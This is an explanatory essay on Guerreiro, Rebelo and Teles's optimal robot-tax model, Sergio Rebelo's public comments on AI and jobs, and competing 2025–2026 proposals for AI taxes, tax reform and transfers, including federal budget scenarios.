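# Sergio Rebelo's robot-tax findings and the policy response to job loss from AI

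## What the robot-tax paper found and why

A robot tax is a tax on the machines and software that firms use in place of workers. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) conclude that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the labour force and stop once they have retired. When they wrote the paper, Sergio Rebelo and João Guerreiro were at Northwestern University, where Rebelo is an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, and Pedro Teles was at the Católica-Lisbon business school and Portugal's central bank. They released a first draft in 2017, after Bill Gates reopened the debate by proposing a robot tax, and rebuilt the model more than once before the *Review of Economic Studies* published the article. The December 2020 revision of their discussion paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), has the same title and abstract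 as the article and sets out the model and its figures in full.

Rebelo and colleagues use "robot" to mean any input to production that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, so accounting software counts if it does both. Routine workers are people whose tasks such inputs can take over. Everyone else is non-routine and gains from automation. The paper's robot tax is proportional to what firms spend on these inputs. "AI tax" is a looser term for any tax aimed at the use or supply of AI, including a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process. The two taxes overlap only to the extent that AI fits the paper's definition of a robot. It is an open question how well general-purpose AI, meaning today's large language models and the agents built on them, fits that definition, because it can do many kinds of cognitive work, some of it non-routine.

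### The rule against taxing inputs

Economists have a long-standing reason to reject a robot tax. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production efficiency theorem, under which a government with enough other taxes should not tax goods used to make other goods. Taxing an input pushes firms towards a costlier way of making the same output, which leaves the economy with less to share out. A government that can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of labour can redistribute without that waste. Robots are an input, so under the theorem a government should not tax them.

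"Enough other taxes" is a demanding condition, however. Here it would mean charging a routine worker and a non-routine worker different amounts even when both earn $800 a week, and a tax office can't see which kind of worker earned the $800 or in how many hours. Rebelo and colleagues therefore assume a Mirrleesian income tax, the best one available to a government that can see people's earnings but not their type or hours. The tax schedule can have any shape, but it must be the same for everyone.

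Atkinson and Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, even with a single income-tax schedule for all workers, inputs should go untaxed if workers are perfect substitutes who differ only in how much they get done in an hour. Productivity alone then sets relative wages, so a tax on machines cannot shift them. In the robot model, routine and non-routine workers do different jobs. Robots compete with routine workers and help non-routine ones, so a tax on robots raises routine wages and lowers non-routine wages. Naito showed in 1999 that this sort of imperfect substitution can justify an exception to the rule against taxing inputs, and the robot tax applies that result.

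### What a narrower wage gap buys

A government that can tax incomes still has a reason to care about wages before tax, as an invented example shows. Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $50. A routine worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week. The government wants to top that up with a transfer, but it can base the transfer only on income. A non-routine worker could cut back to 16 hours, earn the same $800 and collect the same transfer. If the transfer is large enough, non-routine workers will prefer this to working a full week, and the people meant to fund the transfer will start claiming it. This limits how much the government can give routine workers.

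If a robot tax moves the two wages to $21 and $49, the routine worker makes $840 in 40 hours, and the non-routine worker needs about 17.1 hours to match that. Imitating the routine worker now takes about an hour more each week than it did without the tax, so the government can raise the transfer somewhat before anyone finds imitation worthwhile. The benefit of a robot tax is this narrowing of the pre-tax wage gap, called wage compression. The argument doesn't depend on raising revenue, because automation in the model increases both output and total tax receipts.

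In symbols, non-routine workers stick to their own jobs and hours as long as

u(cₙ, lₙ) ≥ u(cᵣ, (wᵣ/wₙ) × lᵣ),

where u is the utility a worker gets from consumption c and hours of work l, w is the hourly wage, and the subscripts mark non-routine and routine workers. The last term on the right is the imitator's hours, 16 in the example. A higher wᵣ/wₙ means more hours for the imitator and a looser constraint.

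In the simplest version of the model, nobody can change occupation. Robots and routine workers can do the same tasks equally well, so wherever firms use both, the routine wage equals the price of a robot including tax, wᵣ = (1 + τ)φ, where φ is the cost of making a robot and τ is the tax rate. A 1 percent increase in that price raises the routine wage by 1 percent and lowers the non-routine wage by (1 − α)/α percent, where α is the share of output that goes to non-routine workers. Rebelo and colleagues put α at 0.48, which makes the fall about 1.1 percent.

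The tax also wastes output, but very little at low rates. With hours of work held constant, their formula implies that a 1 percent tax destroys about 0.01 percent of the net output that comes from non-routine labour, a 5 percent tax about 0.26 percent, and a 10 percent tax about 0.9 percent. At low rates, the gain from loosening the constraint grows faster than this waste. So if the temptation to imitate limits redistribution, and some routine workers still have jobs, a small tax is better than none, which is how the authors prove that the best rate is above zero. Under full automation, the same proof gives a rate of exactly zero. Routine workers then do no paid work and an imitator would not have to work either, so the wage ratio no longer matters and the tax would only waste output.

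### Workers who can still choose and workers who cannot

Helping routine workers also gives people less reason to train for non-routine work. A model with fixed occupations leaves out this effect, so the full model lets people choose their skills. Each period lasts a decade. People work for the first four periods of their adult lives and are retired for the last two, so several generations share the labour market. Robots get cheaper every decade. Before starting work, each person permanently chooses a routine or non-routine occupation. Non-routine skills take some people more effort to acquire than others, and people acquire them when the gain in lifetime utility outweighs that effort.

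This gives the government two ways to help. It can move income from non-routine to routine workers, which the paper calls direct redistribution. It can also keep non-routine work rewarding enough that fewer people end up in routine jobs, which the paper calls indirect redistribution.

For people already at work in 2018, when the calculation starts, only the direct route is open. They chose their occupations years ago, so generosity towards the routine workers among them discourages nobody from training. That generosity is limited because non-routine workers of the same generation might imitate routine workers, which a robot tax makes less attractive. The youngest of these routine workers have three decades left before retirement.

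If the government promises a comfortable life in routine work, more of the people who have yet to choose an occupation will go into it. In the version of the model fitted to American data, the government does better by leaving a wide gap in lifetime welfare between routine and non-routine workers. The gap is wide enough that no non-routine worker in these later generations wants to imitate a routine one. A robot tax would then reduce output while loosening a constraint that no longer binds.

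Rebelo and colleagues prove only part of this. They show that robots should be taxed in any decade when imitation limits redistribution within some working generation, provided that generation's routine members still work and no routine worker is tempted to imitate a non-routine one. They also prove that the best tax rate tends to zero in the very long run if the economy settles into steady growth with automation still incomplete. This holds even if nobody can acquire new skills, because routine workers' hours shrink towards zero as robots get cheaper. (Slavík and Yazici had found that a permanent tax on equipment was best, but their 2014 model has no technical progress.) The three-decade limit comes from a computation with one set of parameters. When Rebelo and colleagues reran the model with the numbers of routine and non-routine workers following a preset path, the tax was higher and fell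 towards zero only slowly.

### The rates and what they achieve

The model's parameters are based on US data from 1987 to 2017. In 1987, 56 percent of workers were in routine occupations, and non-routine workers earned 1.19 times as much per hour as routine workers. Rebelo and colleagues chose the cost of robots, its rate of decline and the spread of training costs so that the model matches the later rise in that ratio and the movement of workers out of routine jobs. With these choices, robot costs fall slowly, by about 2 percent a decade.

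The law already taxes robots a little, through the tax on income from capital. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 10 to 5 percent with the 2017 tax reform, equivalent to a tax on robot purchases falling from 3.8 to 1.8 percent. If this law stays in place, output in the model grows, but routine workers' wages, consumption and welfare all decline. In the simple version of the model, with the same parameters, each 1 percent fall in the cost of robots raises the ratio of non-routine to routine consumption by about 1.7 percent, even after a progressive income tax.

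The optimal robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the one starting in 2028, 0.6 percent in the one starting in 2038, and zero after that. From 2038 on, the optimal tax is therefore lower than the 1.8 percent under existing law.

| | 2018–2027 | 2028–2037 | 2038–2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best robot tax | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage, optimal plan | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.63 |
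| New workers choosing non-routine jobs, optimal plan | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| New workers choosing non-routine jobs, existing taxes | 71% | 74% | 77% |
| Best robot tax if robot costs fall much faster | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Wage multiple if robot costs fall much faster | 1.36 | 2.79 | 5.12 |

Under the model's wage formula, the 5.1 percent tax lowers the wage multiple in the first decade from about 1.53 to 1.38. The multiple then rises again as the tax fades and robots get cheaper.

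The last two rows show the paper's "Moore's law scenario", in which robot costs fall more than ten times as fast, at a pace taken from computer prices. The tax is slightly higher in the first decade, then falls almost to zero. When robots are very cheap, distorting their use does more economic harm, and routine workers work so few hours that a small rise in their wage does little for them. Faster automation therefore produces far more inequality but a shorter-lived robot tax.

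Other changes to the assumptions matter less. If training is harder for more people, the three rates are 5.9, 2.9 and 0.9 percent. Four months earlier, the August 2020 revision of the working paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) had put them at 7, 3 and 1 percent, so the decimals are not very reliable. The low single-digit range seems more reliable, and a separate study by Costinot and Werning, described in MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, found rates of 1 to 3.7 percent.

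Rebelo and colleagues find that a robot tax brings society as a whole a small gain, worth 0.21 percent of consumption. They get this figure by comparing the optimal plan with one that has the best possible income tax and no robot tax. The robot tax also transfers income between groups of current workers. Some routine workers already in their jobs gain as much as 2.2 percent of consumption, while their non-routine contemporaries lose about as much. The tax makes almost no difference to people who start work after it has ended. The 0.21 percent also depends on the comparison, because an ideal income tax, which no country has, does most of the redistributing before the robot tax is added.

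### A promise that later governments would want to break

The plan works only if young people believe that routine workers will get only modest help in future. Once they have chosen their occupations, the government no longer has that reason to limit the help. A government in 2050, like the one in 2018, would find older routine workers who can no longer retrain, and it could raise welfare by its own measure by taxing robots again and giving those workers more. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

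Under the paper's optimal plan, a government starting in 1988 would have taxed robots at 9.1, 2.9 and 0.7 percent in successive decades and stopped in 2018. A government that starts planning in 2018 would begin with a tax of 5.1 percent. The two calculations begin with different workforces because nobody followed the 1988 plan, but the later government has the same motive to start afresh as the earlier one.

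In the model with preset skills, routine workers are treated more generously. When Rebelo and colleagues kept that treatment but let young people choose their skills in response, the share choosing non-routine work fell by almost 40 percentage points. The published tax rates assume perfect commitment, meaning that a government can bind all its successors, and Rebelo and colleagues do not work out what happens without it. Taxing robots for three decades and then not at all is therefore the best plan for a government that can keep its word, not a forecast.

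### The 2017 draft and redistribution in the long run

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) issued the first draft as a working paper that September. Its model did not include different generations or let workers choose their skills. Instead, it had two groups of equal size who could not change occupations. The researchers used it to compare how different tax systems would perform as the cost of robots fell. Because a Mirrleesian tax is complex and hard to put into practice, they also tested a simple income tax roughly like the American one, first alone and then with a lump-sum rebate, an equal payment to everyone regardless of earnings, which amounts to a minimum income.

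| Tax system in the 2017 draft | Highest robot tax | Robot cost at which automation is complete | Robot cost at which routine workers are better off than before automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrleesian income tax | 10% | 52% of starting cost | 70% of starting cost |
| Simple income tax with rebate | 35% | 40% | 42% |
| Simple income tax, no rebate | 33% | never | 18% |

The robot tax is much larger under the two simple systems, presumably because a blunter income tax leaves more of the redistribution to the robot tax. This is a reason not to treat 5 percent as a ceiling for a country with an ordinary tax code. In every case the tax is useful only while automation is partial. Without a rebate, automation always stays partial, because people with no earnings would have nothing to live on, so routine workers keep working at ever lower wages. With a rebate, or with the Mirrleesian tax, they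 eventually stop working and the robot tax falls to zero. They then live on transfers and are better off than under current taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this outcome to *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's novel about a society in which engineers work and the state supports everyone else.

The conclusion changed in stages. In January 2018, Guerreiro and colleagues added a choice of occupation, and in their examples the robot tax now reached zero before automation was complete. In a later draft, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019) kept the rebate but found that the economy reaches full automation at a definite date only under the simple tax with transfers. Under the Mirrleesian tax, it approaches full automation but never reaches it. By December 2020, the paper no longer included the simple taxes or the rebate. Kellogg's web page for the journal article, Rebelo, Guerreiro and Teles (2022),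 still shows the 2019 abstract with its lump-sum rebate, so readers can easily credit the published version with a finding from an earlier one.

The versions differ most on redistribution in the long run. In the 2017 draft, the better tax systems end with large, permanent transfers to people without work, and nobody can avoid needing them by training. In the later model, future routine workers are treated less generously than those already in their jobs in 2018, so that people still choose to acquire skills. Rebelo and colleagues describe little direct redistribution between routine and non-routine workers, but some remains. In the equations for the distant future, routine workers supply no labour and still consume, which is possible only if non-routine workers support them. The plan is designed to keep that group small. By the decade starting in 2048, one new worker in ten chooses routine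 work, compared with one in five under existing taxes.

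## What Rebelo has said in public about robots, AI and jobs

Rebelo's public remarks on robots and AI appear mainly in Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine about its professors' research for general readers. He explained the robot tax most fully there in December 2017, three months after the first draft of the paper, to the writer Jake J. Smith for *How a “Robot Tax” Could Reduce Income Inequality* (2017).

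### The case Rebelo made in 2017

When Rebelo heard Bill Gates call for a robot tax, he had serious doubts, because economists have a long-standing rule against taxing inputs. He and his co-authors expected to confirm that rule. "Maybe there would not even be a paper to write," he recalled thinking. Instead they found that "under some circumstances, it actually is optimal to tax robots."

Rebelo expected that if governments did nothing, routine workers would keep working for less and less, rather than lose all routine work to machines, as many people assume. They would accept lower wages because they have families to feed and little safety net. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $12, no employer will pay a person more than that, and when the machine's cost falls to $6, the wage has to fall too. Rebelo called this "a very, very tough scenario for routine workers." Other workers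 prosper. In Smith's example, a doctor who operates with a robot's help can treat more patients than one without. Total income grows, and so does the gap between the two groups.

Rebelo insisted that this was already happening. He pointed out that college graduates, who are more likely to do non-routine work, were the only Americans whose median wage had risen since 1979. That fits the model, but much besides automation has changed since then, and wage trends by education can't show how much of the gap automation caused.

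Rebelo thought that a robot tax on its own would have to be extremely high to do much about inequality. In the simple version of the model, the routine wage equals the price of a robot including tax. If the cost of making robots halves, it takes a 100 percent tax to keep that wage from falling, and if the cost drops by four-fifths, it takes a 400 percent tax. With taxes that high, non-routine workers would use far fewer of the machines that make them productive, and the economy would lose much of what automation had added.

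The low single-digit rates in the published paper don't contradict this, because they assume an ideal income tax alongside the robot tax.

Rebelo preferred to let robots raise output and then "redistribute the bounty that comes from technology." Ideally, a government would leave robots untaxed and transfer income directly from non-routine to routine workers. But it can't easily tell the two groups apart, so he and his co-authors instead combined a robot tax with a minimum income, which doesn't require that distinction. They concluded that everyone could then benefit from automation.

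Rebelo's policy, which was not a plan to save routine jobs, leads to more complete automation than doing nothing would, because the minimum income lets people turn down work that pays next to nothing.

### Which version of the paper he was describing

Smith's article describes the 2017 draft and doesn't mention taxing robots for three decades and then stopping, because Rebelo and colleagues added that schedule later. The 2017 interview therefore doesn't support a three-decade tax, which comes from a different model.

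Rebelo and colleagues favoured a minimum income in the 2017 draft but do not test one in the published paper. Rebelo may well still favour one.

### South Korea cut a subsidy

Smith also wrote that South Korea had introduced tax penalties for companies that automate jobs, making it the first country with a robot tax. This is Smith's statement, not a quotation from Rebelo, and it is wrong. South Korea had decided to subsidise automation less.

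Companies in South Korea could subtract part of what they spent on automation equipment from their corporate tax bill. In August, Yoon (2017) reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that the government planned to reduce this deduction by up to two percentage points. The plan also extended the deduction, which was due to expire at the end of 2017, to the end of 2019. An industry source told Yoon that the measure was "not about a direct tax on robots," though one could see it as a similar kind of policy. Newspapers in several countries nevertheless called it a robot tax.

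*Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), a German dissertation with a chapter on the reform, gives the final rates. From 2018 the credit fell from 5 to 3 percent of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, while small firms kept their 7 percent. A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on automation now saved $3,000 in tax instead of $5,000. The government wanted to trim tax breaks for big companies and help smaller ones compete with them, not to protect workers from robots.

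For a firm deciding whether to buy a robot, though, losing two points of subsidy costs as much as paying a 2 percent tax. The American tax on robots fell by about that much after the 2017 tax reform. The Korean cut is therefore close to an experiment on a small robot tax. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where the Korean cut affected many firms. In the dissertation's version of the study, Korean industries installed 28 percent fewer robots relative to the same industries in Japan.

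A 28 percent fall is a surprisingly large response to a 2 percent rise in cost. The same government was also raising other taxes and cutting research credits for large firms, which may have made companies more cautious about investing in general. Robot installations in Japan vary a lot from year to year, so Japan is an unreliable comparison.

The effect on jobs is less certain. Holtmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that affected firms hired more people. In the 2026 version, the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero, and only firms with easier access to money took on more workers. The dissertation also describes a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose by about 3.8 percent in one group of mid-sized firms while earnings per worker fell. The firms may have hired lower-paid people, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone took a pay cut.

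These results give some support to Rebelo's premise that robots and workers can substitute for each other, but they don't show the rise in routine workers' wages that his tax is meant to produce.

### Rules for AI systems

Over the next six years, Rebelo's contributions to Kellogg Insight dealt mostly with the pandemic, inflation and other economic topics. He returned to automation in February 2024, when Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) described his work with Guerreiro and Teles on AI harms such as disinformation and disrupted financial markets, but not lost jobs. In their model, the more an algorithm differs from existing ones, the less anyone knows about the damage it might do. Banning the riskiest uses is not enough, because a seemingly safe algorithm can prove harmful. Testing everything is wasteful, which Rebelo compared to running a new clinical trial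 "because you changed the color of an aspirin pill." He favoured beta testing, meaning trials in a controlled setting before release, with exemptions for minor changes, and limited liability, which makes developers pay for harm up to a cap. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this combination comes close to the best outcome when testing is inexpensive. In the paper's May 2026 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed the proposal so that the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. They also find that Pigouvian taxes, which charge developers for the harm they cause, fall short of the best outcome, partly because a regulator can't observe what developers expect their algorithms to do. This finding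 does not apply to a robot tax, which has a different purpose.

### Generative AI and the advice to adapt

Rebelo spoke more directly about AI and jobs in a webinar. Kellogg Insight's *Webinar* (2024) advertised an hour-long session with him on 19 November 2024 about how AI became so powerful and how it might affect jobs and the wider economy. The following August, Kellogg Insight's *Take 5* (2025), a round-up of professors' views on AI, included his remarks from a "recent webinar", probably this one.

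Rebelo stressed there how long AI had taken to work, and credited governments with funding the research through 50 years of failure. He thought giving up on AI tools out of fear was a mistake, since people who do so will only fall further behind. He said the first workers to be replaced will be "those who don't know how to use AI," and that "people who know how to use AI" will replace them. Another Kellogg professor, Hatim Rahman, argued in the same article that AI would take a long time to affect most careers, but Rebelo did not say that jobs are safe.

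Rebelo's advice to learn the tools is probably good for someone deciding what to do next week. An employer may find it hard to replace a worker entirely with a chatbot, but easy to give that worker's tasks to a colleague who uses one to do twice as much. The doctor with the surgical robot in the 2017 article has the same kind of advantage over a doctor without one.

The competition Rebelo described in the webinar, between people who use the technology and people who don't, does not exist in the robot-tax paper's model. Workers in the model choose their occupation for life, so a routine worker of 50 cannot learn to benefit from robots, and all non-routine workers already benefit from them.

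Rebelo's remark is still compatible with the paper if learning to use a tool is different from changing occupation. A bookkeeper may learn to use AI in a few weeks and keep her job for longer, yet be unable to retrain as a surgeon. The remark would then be about which workers in an occupation are replaced first, and the paper about what happens to the whole occupation.

Advice to adapt may also work for one person but fail when everyone follows it, because adapting can determine who keeps a job without changing how many jobs there are. Suppose ten people draft contracts, and AI lets each one who learns to use it do twice as much. If only one learns, that person is safer than the other nine. If all ten learn, five can do the work of ten, and five jobs are at risk unless customers want many more contracts.

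If older workers could adapt well enough to gain from automation, the case for the robot tax would be weaker, because generous help could then discourage them from retraining, just as it discourages young people from training. The quoted remarks are too short to show whether Rebelo now thinks older workers are better able to adapt than his model assumes.

In these articles, Rebelo does not apply the robot-tax result to generative AI, and he does not appear to have done so in press interviews in English or Portuguese. The case for an AI tax based on his paper is mainly other people's inference, though the paper's broad definition of a robot gives them some basis for it. Rebelo's own published advice on generative AI is to learn to use it.

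## Rival answers to job loss from AI: new taxes, wider tax reform and transfers

Rebelo advises workers to learn to use AI tools, but governments also have to decide what to do for people who lose their jobs anyway. They received many proposals in 2025 and 2026. Some politicians and business leaders want to tax AI companies, or the firms that replace workers with AI. Some economists would rather remove the advantage that existing taxes give to machines. Others would leave businesses' use of AI untaxed and rely on general taxes and transfers.

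### Taxing AI and the firms that use it

In a 2017 interview with Quartz, Bill Gates proposed taxing a robot about as much as the worker it replaces had paid in income and payroll taxes. He wanted to spend the money on work that still needs people, such as teaching and care for the elderly, and he was willing to slow automation. His tax could be far higher than the 5.1 percent that Rebelo and colleagues recommend for the first decade. If the worker's taxes came to a quarter of his pay, and the robot cost as much each year as he did, the rate would be 25 percent, about five times theirs.

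Gates returned to the idea on 26 August 2026. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Goryachev (2026) quotes him as saying that a tax would "slow the rush away from human labor a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Gates also wanted to reserve some jobs for people, because a 55-year-old construction worker can't simply move into elder care. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he wanted to tax AI tokens as well as robots, partly because fewer people would be paying income tax. Neither writer reports a rate or an end date for the tax.

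The tax in the robot-tax paper is meant to help workers like the 55-year-old, and there is a good argument for giving them time. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that fewer people lose their jobs if demand for a skill falls gradually, because some workers retire and newcomers train for something else. They cite a study of American telephone operators, who tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade after mechanical switches arrived. In the robot-tax model, wages fall but nobody loses a job and has to look for another, so the model may understate the benefit of a delay.

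Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Gates's tax two days later. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys because productive companies grow and hire, and he pointed to the demand for electricians and plumbers at new data centres. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, objected that governments should tax profits, not the tools that produce them. Huang may be right about the total number of jobs, but a 55-year-old accountant who has been laid off gains little from a shortage of electricians.

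*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report Senator Bernie Sanders commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, called for a robot tax on large corporations. Its summary gives no rate or end date for the tax, which is one item on a long list that includes a 32-hour work week and giving workers at least a fifth of large companies' stock. The proposals made in 2026 are more specific.

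| Proposal | What it would tax | Rate and duration | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate minority report, October 2025 | Large corporations, through a robot tax | None given in the summary | Workers harmed by AI |
| House bill by Jacobs, Casar and Foushee | Major AI companies' tokens or their AI revenue, whichever yields more | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising once unemployment passes 5%; no end date reported | New jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
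| Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares | 50%, once | The public, through a fund that holds the shares |
| Senator Ron Wyden's plan | New data centres, through smaller tax breaks and an excise tax | None reported | Affected workers and communities |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan | AI companies, partly according to the energy their data centres use | None reported | Investment in workers |

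When Osmonbekov described the four 2026 plans on 1 September, all were still proposals, and the House bill was only weeks old. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The House bill's opening rates are close to those in the robot-tax paper. But the bill's tax rises as more people lose their jobs, while the paper's tax falls as routine workers do less paid work and have less to gain from higher wages. The bill's sponsors want money for public jobs, and the need for that money grows with unemployment. A token tax also makes AI more expensive, though, for people whose work it improves.

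Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, see a conflict between slowing AI and raising money from it. A tax high enough to cut AI use sharply leaves little to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Gates wants to slow AI somewhat and also raise some money. The tax in Rebelo's paper largely avoids this conflict because it only needs to narrow the wage gap slightly.

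Sanders's share tax would not make AI more expensive to use, so it could give the public a stake in AI without discouraging firms from adopting it. But the government would have difficulty convincing investors that it will impose the tax only once, and those who expect a second levy will put less money into the next AI company.

### Correcting a tax code that favours machines

Gates complained that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," and some research supports him. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the effective American tax rate is 25 percent or more on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software. The Congressional Budget Office's more recent estimate for new equipment, which Dynan and colleagues use, is about 6 percent.

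Suppose an employee is willing to do a job for $30,000 after tax and costs the employer $40,000. A machine can do the same job for $36,000. The firm saves $4,000 by buying the machine, but the economy spends $36,000 to replace work that someone would have done for $30,000. If labor and machines were taxed equally, the firm would have kept the employee. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this makes some automation wasteful, whatever its effect on inequality.

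Rebelo and colleagues have a different reason for taxing robots, which is only to redistribute. Their optimal plan already sets every other tax at its best level, so there is no bias to correct. For the first two decades, both arguments support taxing robots more than existing law does. From 2038 they conflict, because the plan's robot tax fades away, while a correction for biased taxes would have to last as long as the bias.

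The correction could come from lower taxes on work. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent, a much stronger incentive to hire than a 5 percent robot tax. It would also be very expensive, because payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), and much of the benefit would go to employers of people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten. Higher taxes on capital would raise revenue, but they would also fall on machines that make workers more productive. Where neither reform is possible, Acemoglu and colleagues see a case for a tax on automation alone.

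### Leaving AI untaxed and redistributing the gains

Mann (2026), in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, reports that in November 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said tax systems must adapt because AI may shrink taxable income, but did not propose an AI tax. In an earlier report, the IMF advised against taxing AI investment and suggested higher taxes on corporate profits, interest, dividends and capital gains, according to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*.

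Korinek and Lockwood set out the reasoning in their framework for the Brookings Institution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and the two say the company had no input into the framework.) They distinguish AI that people consume from AI that firms use to make something else. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription works like a sales tax, but a tax on the tokens a manufacturer uses raises its costs and then its customers' costs. The same product may be taxed several times before anyone consumes it. They would therefore allow token taxes only on final users. They compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

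They would rely more on consumption taxes to replace taxes on labour. Consumption taxes can be progressive if the government taxes income minus savings at rising rates. They would also tax rents, such as monopoly profits. Rents are returns above what it takes to get someone to invest, so the investment is still worth making after the tax.

Rebelo and colleagues would tax robots now and stop later, while Korinek and Lockwood would leave AI capital untaxed now and perhaps tax it later, if AI systems come to run companies and reinvest most of what they earn. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then raise too little to pay for government. The two plans disagree only about the present, where Korinek and Lockwood apply the rule against taxing inputs and Rebelo and colleagues make an exception to it.

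That exception is worth only 0.21 percent of consumption in the paper, so a government that redistributes well through its other taxes loses little by not taxing robots. In the paper's 2017 draft, where income taxes are cruder, the best robot tax rises above 30 percent. Not every government redistributes well, and Dynan and colleagues note that the large American tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025 worked against redistribution. The case for leaving AI untaxed therefore depends heavily on whether governments make the transfers.

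Wage insurance is one transfer that suits older workers. Until 2022, an American programme for people who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Studies that Dynan and colleagues cite found that eligible workers were more likely to find work and earned more in the short run. The government in the robot-tax paper can observe only what people earn, but a real government can also see that someone lost a job and took a worse one. It would struggle to prove that AI was the cause, however, and might have to cover everyone who is laid off.

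The minimum income that Rebelo preferred in 2017 is simpler because nobody has to establish who lost what to AI, but it may attract less public support. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, respondents imagined a future in which machines do almost all paid work. Thirty-nine percent wanted a guaranteed public job for anyone who asks, and 31 percent a monthly payment to every adult. The House bill, which would spend its money on jobs, is closer to the more popular choice.

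### Will automation shrink tax revenue?

Gates wants a tax on machines partly to replace the income and payroll taxes that displaced workers would stop paying. In the robot-tax model, automation increases total tax receipts, so there is no loss to replace. But the simple version of that model has no shareholders who keep the gains. Firms buy robots at cost, and the gains go to non-routine workers as wages, which are subject to income tax. If AI's gains go to owners of capital, whose income the government taxes more lightly, the model is a poor guide to revenue.

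Dynan and colleagues estimated how four scenarios would affect the federal budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They start from the official projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 to 175 percent of GDP.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
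| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

AI improves the budget in all four scenarios, but most of the improvement does not come from higher tax revenue as a share of GDP. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, and only 2 come from revenue. Revenue still rises in dollars, roughly in proportion to GDP, which ends up 16 percent larger than projected.

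The last scenario is closest to what Gates fears. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15 percent of the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9 percent of the top fifth's total income. Revenue still grows, because by the end GDP is 35 percent higher than it would have been. Debt falls by 49 points, but it would have fallen by 94 if the new income were taxed at 25.9 percent.

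This supports the paper's finding, but Dynan and colleagues count the tax on new income without subtracting the tax lost when existing wages turn into profits. They think that loss may be small because displaced workers might be mostly low-paid.

RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of American working hours over 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers hit hardest. Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, and highly paid people pay a large share of those taxes. RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices.

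*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, RAND's longer study (Price and Suresh, 2026), models both the loss of 10 percent of jobs and the replacement of all human work. With monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices reduce receipts further. Even if displaced workers find similar pay elsewhere, the damage to the budget is comparable to that of a recession.

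The growth needed to offset such losses can be estimated from the tax rates that Dynan and colleagues use. If pay worth 10 percent of GDP moves from high earners to owners of capital, the government collects 15 percent of it instead of 25.9 percent and loses revenue worth about 1.1 percent of GDP. If all the extra income from growth also goes to capital, GDP has to be about 7 percent higher to replace the lost revenue. In the "capital wins" scenario, GDP is 9 percent higher after a decade, which is enough. The 5 percent gain in the other three scenarios would not be enough if it all went to capital.

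The dispute is therefore largely about growth. Dynan and colleagues assume that machines fully make up for the lost work and that output keeps rising. Price and Suresh expect people who lose their wages to spend less, which hurts businesses and further reduces tax revenue. The Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulated six scenarios for an average rich country and found ten-year revenue ranging from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, before the cost of helping displaced workers. Gates's worry is reasonable, but the robot-tax model can't show whether it is correct.

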